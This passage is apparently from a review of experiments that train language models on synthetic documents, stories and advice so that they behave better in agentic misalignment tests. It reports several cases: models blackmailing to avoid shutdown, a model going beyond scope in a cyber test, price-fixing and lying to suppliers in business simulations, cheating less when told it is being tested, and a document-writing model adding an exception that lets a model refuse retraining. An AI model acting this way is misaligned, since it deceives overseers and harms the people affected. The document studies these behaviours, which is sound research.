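The researchers also tried adding the documents late. One variant included them only in midtraining. Another added them after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens split evenly between synthetic documents and repeated midtraining text. The figures below are for matched questions, and the post-trained models were given the same instruction as before.

| When the documents came | Tokens of documents | Aligned: before → after post-training | Misaligned: before → after post-training |
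|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% → 9% | 51% → 21% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% → 14% | 67% → 42% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% → 9% | 74% → 43% |

Before post-training, documents added late had the strongest effect in both directions, even though there were only a tenth as many. This fits the AI Futures Project's point that recently added text stands out more. After post-training, aligned documents spread throughout training worked as well as those added at the end, and slightly better on the unmatched questions (7% against 9%). Those added during midtraining did worse, at 13%. Because timing and quantity varied together, this comparison doesn't show that starting early helps in itself.

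A developer who already has a pretrained model can get most of the benefit from half a billion tokens at the end of training. Documents about misaligned AIs left the finished model better than the unfiltered one when they were spread throughout pretraining, but worse when they were added late, at 42 to 43% against 34%.

The mean score over seven benchmarks of general ability fell modestly, from 49% to 45% with aligned documents throughout and to 47% when they came late. Some individual scores fell further. With documents throughout, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, and on questions about everyday physical tasks from 66% to 55%. In the late variants, the science score fell only slightly, but the score on a broad test of knowledge fell six points. The researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per version, so they could not measure how much such scores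 vary by chance.

### Stories, personality and bad advice

All these questions concern AI safety. Further experiments tested whether less closely matched text would work, and whether the improvement would extend to other kinds of behaviour.

Tice and colleagues replaced the documents with fiction in two midtraining variants. One used 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other used nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token and whose conduct was based on a list of constitutional principles. Both did much worse than the documents written for the test scenarios, but the invented character had some effect when the prompt told the model to be that character. This suggests that a prior can attach to a name other than "AI".

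The researchers offer several explanations. Stories spend most of their words on plot and scenery, and their good characters seldom face the kind of choice in the test. The stories were also less similar to the test questions than the documents were, which the researchers say may be the main reason. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be too weak to apply a lesson from a story about a friendly companion on a raft to a decision about its own successor. Kutasov and colleagues later had more success with stories in Claude models.

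The models also took a personality test, whose questions were further from AI safety. In one question, a person asks whether it would be all right to destroy a competitor's business in revenge, and the model chooses among four replies, two of them vindictive. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned documents scored lower than the unfiltered model on psychopathy and on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people. Broader traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness hardly changed. Post-training removed most of the differences between versions, so the lasting effect was mostly on the kind of choice the documents described.

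The improvement persisted after further training on harmless data. The researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the misalignment rates stayed roughly the same.

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs did not seem to protect against emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned each of the four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then asked open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. All four versions became misaligned, and none resisted consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the aligned-documents model recommended absolute censorship. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation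 Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, later reduced the damage in a 120-billion-parameter model with specially written documents, though an instruction used during the harmful fine-tuning worked at least as well.

### The retest

In March 2026 a team at OpenAI led by Tomek Korbak published a retest with a stronger model and harder tests. They started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and made three versions:

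1. One version trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in.
2. Another trained on the same number of misaligned documents.
3. The baseline skipped this stage.
4. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions that require reasoning.

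The team left out safety training because it could have amplified or masked the effect of the documents. The three versions scored similarly on science and programming benchmarks. In every alignment test, the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered or acted.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Matched two-option questions | Aligned documents best, baseline next, misaligned documents worst |
| Unmatched two-option questions | Smaller differences |
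| Seven chat tests | Either set of documents as good as the baseline or better; mostly little difference between the two sets |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average |

On the two-option questions, the effect in the retest was in the same direction as in the original experiment. The differences were smaller, partly because all three versions scored much higher than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which left less room for improvement. During reinforcement learning, the scores of the aligned-documents version and the baseline held steady or fell slightly, while those of the misaligned-documents version rose and then fell. OpenAI is more pessimistic in its summary, stating that harm from misaligned documents near the training text tends to disappear with reasoning training. That is hard to reconcile with the clear differences on these questions.

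The chat tests ranged from compliance with OpenAI's model spec to deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic. One of them, the alignment generalization benchmark, presents difficult trade-offs and long-term consequences in fields such as health, economics and law. It scores answers for qualities such as concern for long-term outcomes and respect for people's agency. Of all the tests in either study, it comes closest to measuring whether a model considers the consequences of an act. Training on either set of documents raised scores above the baseline, but the misaligned set raised them more.

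The other was a lightly adapted version of the blackmail scenario from the agentic misalignment tests. Here, the aligned documents produced the better result, and OpenAI describes the differences from the baseline as substantial. This is the only direct evidence in the two studies that such documents help in a goal conflict, and it comes from a single scenario. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which reinforcement learning did not improve the models' behaviour.

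The agentic tests gave the models chances to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose, and included some programming tasks that were impossible without cheating. The aligned-documents version did best in tests of collusion between agents and of falsifying logs, and worst in a test of verifying a long document. On average, the three versions were indistinguishable. Outside the two-option questions, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project's argument implies.

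### Whether the topic or the example did the work

The chat results are hard to explain if a model simply copies the AIs in its training text, because documents about treacherous AIs should then have made its behaviour worse. OpenAI suggests that the documents worked by making the topic more salient. Both sets of documents are full of audits, oversight, deception and shutdowns. Training on either set might make these concepts easier for the model to use, so that reinforcement learning needs fewer examples to teach it good behaviour, whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly.

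The post-training figures of Tice and colleagues fit this account. Their model with misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended at 15% on the unmatched questions, against 31% for the unfiltered model. The style of the documents may also have contributed, because the misaligned ones do not promote the behaviour they describe. One is a textbook chapter about an AI that secretly preserves its own values in its successor. The chapter presents the case as a lesson in practical safety and treats the conduct as deception and a problem, even though the AI goes through with it.

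Other results don't fit the salience account. The AI's choice in the documents clearly mattered on the questions most similar to them. It also mattered in the smaller models when the documents came late in training, since documents about misaligned AIs then left the finished model worse than the unfiltered one. Filtering removed most discussion of AI, which should have made the topic less salient, yet the misalignment rate fell. Most likely both mechanisms operate, with the AI's example affecting behaviour in situations that closely resemble the documents and familiarity with the topic accounting for most of the effect elsewhere.

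The retest also can't rule out that the extra training itself, rather than salience, produced the effect. The baseline had no extra training, so it differed from the other two versions in the amount of text as well as the topic. A fairer test would train one model on 340 million tokens of unrelated documents, and another on the same dilemmas with the AI's decision left out. If the documents without a decision worked as well as the full ones, neither the good example nor the reasons behind it could explain the effect.

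The documents may also have taught the models to recognise tests. OpenAI raises this concern about such training in general, and the content of these documents makes it reasonable. One printed example is a news story about a laboratory that places an AI in "a controlled safety exercise" and watches which option it takes. A model trained on thousands of such stories might behave well in anything that looks like an exercise. Neither study measured whether this happened.

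### How far the original questions lay from the documents

The strongest results in the original experiment come from matched questions, which the documents were written specifically to cover. The models that wrote the documents were given each question with both options and had to paraphrase them. Each question had about 2,800 documents, so a model trained on them could do well by remembering what the AI did in that situation.

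The unmatched questions are better evidence, but they still differ little from the matched ones. The same model wrote them, in the same two-option format and on overlapping topics such as deception, power and obedience to developers. In most of the printed examples, the aligned option is the one in which the AI informs its supervisors or accepts their control. A model might therefore answer most of the questions correctly by learning only to prefer such options, without learning why control or honesty matters.

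In one of the few exceptions, an AI has information that another AI needs to solve a safety-critical problem, but sharing it would require a communication channel that the first AI isn't permitted to use. The answer key counts sharing as aligned, but GPT-5.2 stayed within its permissions. Tice and colleagues accept that questions like this are ambiguous. Reasoning about consequences would be most useful on such questions, where following the rules conflicts with preventing harm, but the test contains too few of them to show whether the documents taught any such reasoning.

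The retest supports this criticism, because the effect was smaller on the unmatched questions than on the matched ones and became inconsistent beyond them. A format closer to real use could have mattered as much as a change of topic. The documents describe an AI's decisions from the outside, but an agent has to make them itself, one action at a time. In their invented trading world, Baines and colleagues similarly found that what a model learned from documents carried over less well to new rules without worked demonstrations of those rules.

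### Reconciling the two studies

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both found an effect on two-option questions and only one ran agentic tests. They also differ in several ways that could explain why the effect was weaker in the larger model:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | 0.34 billion tokens, nothing else mixed in |
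| Stage | Throughout pretraining, or only late | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, with some safety examples | Reasoning training with reinforcement learning, no safety examples |
| Answering | Letter of an option | Written reasoning first |

OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That is possible, but in the smaller models, 500 million tokens added late in training reduced misaligned choices to 1% before post-training. The training stage at which the documents were added is a more plausible explanation. In the original experiment too, documents confined to midtraining lost much of their effect in post-training, where the rate of misaligned choices rose from 6% to 14%. Nobody has yet tested spreading the documents throughout the pretraining of a model that then goes through heavy reinforcement learning.

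Post-training is probably the most important difference between the original experiment and the retest. The conversations and preference pairs in the original experiment trained a model to give good answers, and nothing in them rewarded success regardless of how the model achieved it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming rewards correct results over many attempts, so it has more opportunity to replace habits the model learned from documents. The retest changed the model, the documents and the post-training all at once, so it can't show which of them weakened the effect.

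Geodesic Research, which ran the original experiment, now writes that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through the post-training that leading developers use. It has moved from full pretraining to midtraining, which takes less compute and lets it work with larger models. Its current project uses reinforcement learning to train these larger models, mainly one with 120 billion parameters, as agents to find out how much of their initial good behaviour remains afterwards.

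## Ethical advice, constitution documents and stories in Claude's training

Neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI could tell whether the reasons in their documents mattered, because every document explained the AI's choice. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to an answer with two sets of experiments on Claude models. In the first, they changed how the assistant explains its choices in example conversations, which is post-training. In the second, they trained the model on documents and stories before the conversations, which is a form of midtraining. They conclude from both sets that a model behaves better once it has learned why an action is right. But almost all the evidence that reasons add something to good examples comes from the experiments on conversations.

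The researchers blame Claude 4's blackmail mainly on gaps in its good-conduct training. They also considered whether that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether another part of training had encouraged it. They largely rejected both explanations, partly because further reinforcement learning made even an unmodified baseline behave better. But that reinforcement learning used only environments aimed at harmless behaviour, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training on programming and other skills.

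### Refusals with and without moral reasoning

The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A language model discarded responses in which the assistant took the unethical route. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens. The misalignment rate, averaged over three test scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the scoring model from Anthropic's preference training worked even less well.

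Next the researchers changed how they produced the responses. They added a paragraph to the model's instructions while it wrote, then removed it before training. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, avoid deception and work openly within society's rules. If the model found a rule unjust, it was supposed to object loudly but leave the decision to humans. These responses passed the same kind of screening as before and contained more explicit reasoning about ethics. Training on them cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

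The assistant behaves well in both datasets, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something other than the choice to refuse. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset. But the extra paragraph included a request for particular values as well as for reflection. The model may have learned openness and deference to humans from the new responses, and those values alone might have prevented the blackmail.

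Another variant shows that factors other than better reasoning also help. The researchers put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses and kept it there during training, which they hadn't done with the other paragraphs. This lowered the misalignment rate further, presumably because the model practised behaving well under instructions that encouraged bad behaviour.

### Advice for people who face a dilemma

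In the most efficient dataset, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one conversation, which the researchers picked at random, the security architect of a regional power grid asks how far to raise the limit on what automated defences may do without approval, because attackers are moving faster than staff can approve countermeasures. The assistant declines to name a number. It notes that an automated response once cut off power to 47,000 customers, that a higher limit could make the next mistake bigger, and that hospitals depend on the grid in a heatwave. It suggests letting automation take small, reversible steps while people approve the larger ones.

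Just 3 million tokens of such advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples:

| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The assistant refuses the unethical route | 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant refuses and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
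| The assistant advises a person with a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers produced the advice in six steps:

1. They divide Claude's constitution into sections, so that different prompts can cover different parts of it.
2. A model generates scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafts the user's message. The researchers preferred it to the more capable Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to agentic misalignment.
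4. Claude reviews the message and improves it, for example by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
5. A model writes a first response under extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reads the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

The researchers then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without the fourth step, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the sixth, it was 19%, hardly better than with no added examples. Even the unrewritten responses came from a model that had been instructed to follow the constitution.

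This result counts against one explanation of OpenAI's retest, that such text helps mainly by making a topic more salient. The conversations dealt with the same kinds of dilemma with and without the final rewriting, but only the rewritten ones made much difference, so the quality of the advice mattered a great deal.

It is less clear which aspect of quality mattered. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. But in the last step, Claude rewrote the response to fit the constitution, which could have made the advice sounder, changed its tone or made it more respectful of human decisions, as well as improving the reasons. The researchers don't report a version with the same rewritten advice but no explanations, which they would have needed to measure how much the reasons contributed.

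The advice conversations also resemble the test in some ways, although they involve no AI under threat and don't require the assistant to act. When the researchers generated the scenarios, they gave the model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and then asked for relevant principles from the constitution. A user who is tempted to get around oversight for a good cause is in much the same moral position as an agent tempted to blackmail Kyle.

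Anthropic's automated alignment assessment gives better evidence that the training on advice generalises, because it covers a broader range of misconduct than the three test scenarios. On an older version of the assessment, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like examples. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Those two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison between the experimental models is stronger evidence.

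### Consequences, principles and integrity

Before this training, the model blackmailed Kyle after considering what a shutdown would do to its goal, but not what exposure would do to him. In a transcript from after the training, the model lists five options, from blackmail to compliance, and briefly notes that the evidence could destroy Kyle's marriage. It objects mainly that blackmail is manipulative, violates Kyle's privacy and puts the model's own survival ahead of its integrity. It adds that blackmail would set a precedent for AIs behaving unethically under threat, and that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown should be shut down.

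The model finally decides to comply because the company's leaders approved the shutdown through a legitimate process. That reason is reasonable in this scenario, but it doesn't show what the model would do if Kyle were acting without authority. A model that refused mainly because of the harm to Kyle would have the same reason to refuse whether or not he had authority.

In the power-grid conversation, the assistant gives more weight to consequences, considering who would lose power and how much worse an outage would be in hot weather. It still leaves the decision to the staff responsible for the grid.

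One of the plain refusals in the first dataset shows how reasoning about consequences can favour the wrong act. The assistant inspects damaged fishing boats and may lose its job to a rival system that has repeatedly missed serious faults. It concludes that more boats will fail if the rival takes over. Staff have suggested sabotaging the rival. The assistant's forecast implies that sabotage might prevent accidents, but it refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks.

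The example from the more effective dataset traces fewer consequences. Its assistant, given a chance to alter performance data, cites its opposition to deception, the rule against falsifying records and an email warning that unauthorised changes are grounds for dismissal. Two examples can't represent thousands of transcripts, but the extra paragraph used to produce the better dataset has the same emphasis. It mentions honesty, rules, uncertainty and human authority, but not the people whom an act might harm. The drop to 3% is therefore evidence for explaining conduct by principles, but doesn't show that practice in tracing consequences would work as well.

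### Constitution documents and stories

The document experiments began with base models, which had finished pretraining but had not yet learned to act as assistants. The researchers trained them on synthetic documents, then on a small set of general example conversations. They trained a baseline model on the conversations alone. The conversations did not target any particular behaviour, so a difference in how the two models behave can reasonably be attributed to the documents.

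To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand narrower kinds. Claude then drafted documents of each kind, and a fresh copy of the model revised them against the constitution. A final scoring step removed any that still conflicted with it. The documents could be neutral about the constitution or critical of it, but they could never show Claude breaking it. The most effective ones either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might write about their country's constitution.

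The other material was fiction. In an early experiment, the researchers gave a base model the constitution and prompted it to continue with a story about a superintelligent AI that embodied it. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct. A later set of about 12,000 stories, totalling 30 million tokens, focused more on the character's inner life. The narrator describes how the AI reaches a decision, sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Many of the stories are about ordinary conversations, and the researchers did not design any of them to target blackmail.

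Adding these stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. A large mixture that emphasised positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A varied corpus of more than 300 million tokens, which also included some fiction, had cut it from over 60% to 25%. Results improved with corpus size up to 350 million tokens, but the smaller corpora were not random samples of the larger ones, so their content varied too.

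The 19% blackmail rate after document training can't be compared directly with the 1% misconduct rate after advice training. The document experiments counted only blackmail and started from a model that blackmailed in about two-thirds of runs, whereas the advice experiments averaged three kinds of misconduct. Still, a model that blackmails someone in about one run in five is far from safe. Document training gave post-training a better starting point but did not replace it.

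Fiction worked much better here than in Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model. The models differed, but so did the stories, which here were about AIs and explained the characters' thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether including those thoughts mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well. Repeating the training with the same plots but without the characters' thoughts would help settle this.

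### The same content as chat

The researchers also tested whether the format of the text mattered. For each document in every set, Claude invented a question a user might ask, and a lightly rephrased version of the document became the assistant's answer. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations.

Every kind of document taught the model what the constitution says better than its chat version did, and made the model less likely to make things up about the constitution. The documents were only slightly better on open-ended questions about the model's values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model mostly acquires knowledge from documents and learns from chat how to use it. A model trained on answers about an unfamiliar constitution might also conclude that the assistant tends to invent facts about itself.

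This comparison measured knowledge and stated values but not blackmail, so it can't show whether documents change conduct in a goal conflict more than chat does. Among the document-trained models, though, those that answered questions about the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the values and were not just reciting the text.

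A model that has learned about Claude as a character in documents does not necessarily treat that character as itself. After document training, a model could give one answer when asked what Claude thinks and another when asked what it thinks itself. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5 and in experimental models whose example conversations followed the constitution closely.

### Persistence through reinforcement learning

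To test whether the effect would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The baseline had only general example conversations. The second had constitution documents followed by the same conversations. The other two had the documents followed by better conversations, either about harmless behaviour or about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments designed to teach harmlessness.

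The benefit of the documents and the better conversations lasted through this training, and conduct continued to improve. This result looks better than the one from OpenAI's retest, but OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded success in reasoning tasks, while Anthropic's rewarded harmless conduct, which the documents also encouraged. A harder test would be training in environments that encourage cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat there.

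The researchers also improved conduct without adding any moral explanation. They added tool descriptions to some of Anthropic's chat-only safety environments and made the instructions more varied, while leaving the harmful requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful, including these environments in training reduced misconduct in the agentic tests somewhat faster. Some of the failure in Claude 4 may therefore have come from training in too narrow a range of settings, regardless of the reasons included in that training.

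### Conduct in other settings

One company ran all these experiments, which rely heavily on three fictional scenarios and an automated audit that the company built. Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Claude experiments, tested related documents in open models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might get different results with their own base models. They also acknowledge having no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models become more capable.

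By May 2026, Anthropic had applied these methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The behaviour of these models is therefore relevant, although it can't isolate the effect of one part of their training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement about many attempts, so it doesn't refute the advice experiment, but it makes the transfer in that experiment look like an exception.

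A serious failure came to light in August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three similar incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults resemble those the advice was meant to correct.

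Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, found puzzling moral limits in another Claude model. In its Vending-Bench simulations, a model runs a vending machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a competing quote to put pressure on a supplier and proposed fixing prices with a rival. The model had earlier called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to.

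Andon Labs suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that these limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. A model that had learned to care about consequences should base its limits on harm instead. But Fable 5 often pointed out that it was in a simulation, where neither fraud nor price-fixing hurts anyone, so real harm could not explain why it accepted price-fixing and refused fraud. It may have learned a firmer rule against acts that people commonly call fraud.

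The detectability explanation fits a later model less well. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Both collusion and false quotes can be hard to detect, so detectability alone doesn't explain why the model avoided only one of them. The pattern is closer to Lindsey's description of training that changes behaviour in one context and leaves a related fault in place.

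There is more direct evidence that the chance of being observed affects how models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers a single environment and the author calls it tentative, but the change in Fable 5.2 is large.

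Under Claude's constitution, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure comes from tools that read the model's internal activations. It does not show whether the awareness made conduct better or worse, but it weakens any inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model's written reasoning may also become less informative.

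### Whether a model might come to distrust its makers

If models can recognise tests, they might also recognise documents written to influence them. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* describes how this could go wrong, though its author calls the idea speculative. Nothing else in the training data refers to the invented documents, so a capable model could tell that they are artificial. It might then infer that its developers had manipulated its picture of the world because they did not trust it. If it adopted the role of a fictional character in a similar situation, the child who rebels after discovering that their parents lied about the outside world, it might deceive its developers. *Broadening the training set for alignment* raises a similar concern about training that amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

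The first step is plausible. The essay cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models learned to judge the quality of documents and used their information accordingly. A commenter countered that Slocum and colleagues found that the reliability of a document's source had little effect on how well the training worked. The essay's author replied that this study used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in Tice and colleagues' corpus, and that implanted beliefs that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile.

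Another commenter doubted that a model could form a grudge during pretraining, when it has little awareness of its own situation. It would have to remember the documents later and reason about them. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), suggests that current models can do something like this. During a Vending-Bench run, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. Its memory of the paper, which it had apparently seen in training, led it to treat a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It correctly suspected a test but showed no sign of resenting its developer.

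The last step, from recognition to rebellion, has the least support. Developers use synthetic text for many purposes, and a model has no obvious reason to resent the moral documents in particular. The essay's author replies that a model may well treat text meant to improve its skills differently from text that misrepresents the world. The first commenter thinks that a model that starts without a good example would be more likely to resent its later training. Neither side cites an experiment that measured a model's trust in its developer.

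How well the objection applies depends on what the documents claim. A clearly fictional story deceives nobody. Anthropic really has published a constitution, and the researchers told Claude not to invent facts about it or about the wider world. The essay itself praises the constitution as an honest way to shape a model's values. But the researchers wanted the documents to look like real web pages, and some versions stated that Claude already behaves in a certain way. If the model finds that those statements are false, it has some reason to doubt the documents' other claims.

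Several commenters recommend telling the model that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little to weaken the model's belief in plausible claims, and a reader doesn't need to believe that a story happened. To test the distrust objection, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same documents, one with an honest explanation of their purpose and one without. The developer could then show both copies how they were trained and compare how they behave towards the people who trained them.

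Developers also have to trust the models that write the documents. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Without being asked, Claude added an exception that let a model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, no matter how many documents it was trained on, although the same method taught it other unusual beliefs about itself. This is a single anecdote, and Claude later said it had probably copied a common phrase. Claude also drafts and revises the documents in Anthropic's method, so a similar change could enter the next model's training unless a person noticed it.

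## Explaining the reasons behind rules before fine-tuning

Kutasov and colleagues varied the reasons in Claude's example conversations, but they did not compare documents that gave different reasons for the same conduct. Li and colleagues made that comparison in open models with a method they call model spec midtraining, which has two steps:

1. The researchers write a spec, and a language model turns it into thousands of synthetic documents that discuss it. The model in training reads these as ordinary text, so it learns what the assistant is supposed to do and why before it sees any examples.
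2. The researchers fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant behaves as the spec describes.

If the method works, the documents determine which of several possible motives the model learns from the conversations.

### Identical cheeses, different reasons

The first test uses the cheese preferences that appeared earlier as an example of ambiguous training. In the training conversations, the assistant prefers six cheeses that are more common in America to six European ones. *It's Just a Small Weapon* later reused the same set of cheeses. Li and colleagues started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that had been pretrained but not post-trained. They trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability and accessibility, and the other on documents that attributed them to support for America. They then trained both copies on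 the same conversations about cheese.

Li and colleagues have published the pro-America set, which contains 6,400 documents. These include a product review of a Californian Monterey Jack, a podcast transcript, instructions for annotators and a newsletter for cheese importers. In all of them, an assistant called Llama judges cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry. About 1,400 documents cover the nationalist philosophy behind the preferences, and another 1,600 cover what makes a cheese American.

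After fine-tuning, each model applied its own reason to subjects that the conversations didn't cover. The first model preferred cheaper and more accessible items in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training four times.

Both models trained on the same conversations, so the conversations can't explain the difference. A sceptic could still argue that the reasons didn't affect how the model interpreted the conversations. The documents describe Llama as patriotic, so the model may have picked up patriotism directly from them and then expressed it everywhere.

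Two further results count against that reading. Models that read the documents and then had only general instruction training, with no cheese conversations, extended the value to new subjects less well than models that had both the documents and the conversations. The cheese conversations therefore strengthened a political attitude that they never mentioned, which makes sense if the model had learned to see the preferences as a sign of that attitude. *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, The Decoder's press report on the study, adds that the documents had to present the preference as a direct result of the value, and that including both in the same training data was not enough.

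This is good evidence that explanations steer generalization, and it is harder to explain by topic alone than OpenAI's chat results were. But the steering also worked when the stated reason was arbitrary. The model was given no evidence that patriotism was the better explanation for a taste for cream cheese, yet it generalized toward patriotism anyway. A developer can apparently use a stated reason to steer how a model generalizes, but the cheese experiment doesn't test whether a sound moral argument works better than a poor one.

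Cheese is also an easy case, because models have no strong prior about what liking cream cheese implies. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that documents linking reward hacking to new ethical stances could steer later learning, but documents that had to break the link models already make between reward hacking and bad character did not do so reliably. The steering can also be fragile. Baines and colleagues reproduced the effect in their trading world, then undid it with a small share of conversations that favoured another motive.

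### From cheese to shutdown

For the agentic misalignment tests, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It warns against thinking that the end justifies the means, explains how fear of termination can distort a model's judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending. In each fine-tuning conversation, the user asks one question, such as whether the assistant fears death or being replaced, and the assistant answers it.

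The models were Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, two open models with 32 billion parameters each. The researchers chose versions that the developer had already post-trained, because they wanted to know whether the method would improve models in actual use. "Midtraining" therefore came after post-training, though it normally comes before. The result is evidence about adding explanations before a round of fine-tuning, and only indirectly about adding them before a model has learned to be an assistant.

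| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row shows the main alternative, which follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Li and colleagues write that neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to the combination. This is clearly true of Qwen2.5-32B, where the conversations removed 20 points of misconduct and the combination removed 63. In Qwen3-32B, the conversations with reasoning removed 40 points by themselves and the combination removed 47, so there was much less misconduct left for the documents to reduce.

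The documents also reduced the need for written reasoning in the conversations. Models trained on the documents and then on conversations without reasoning did better than models trained only on conversations with reasoning. This could help developers who want to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, since training that reasoning directly may make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

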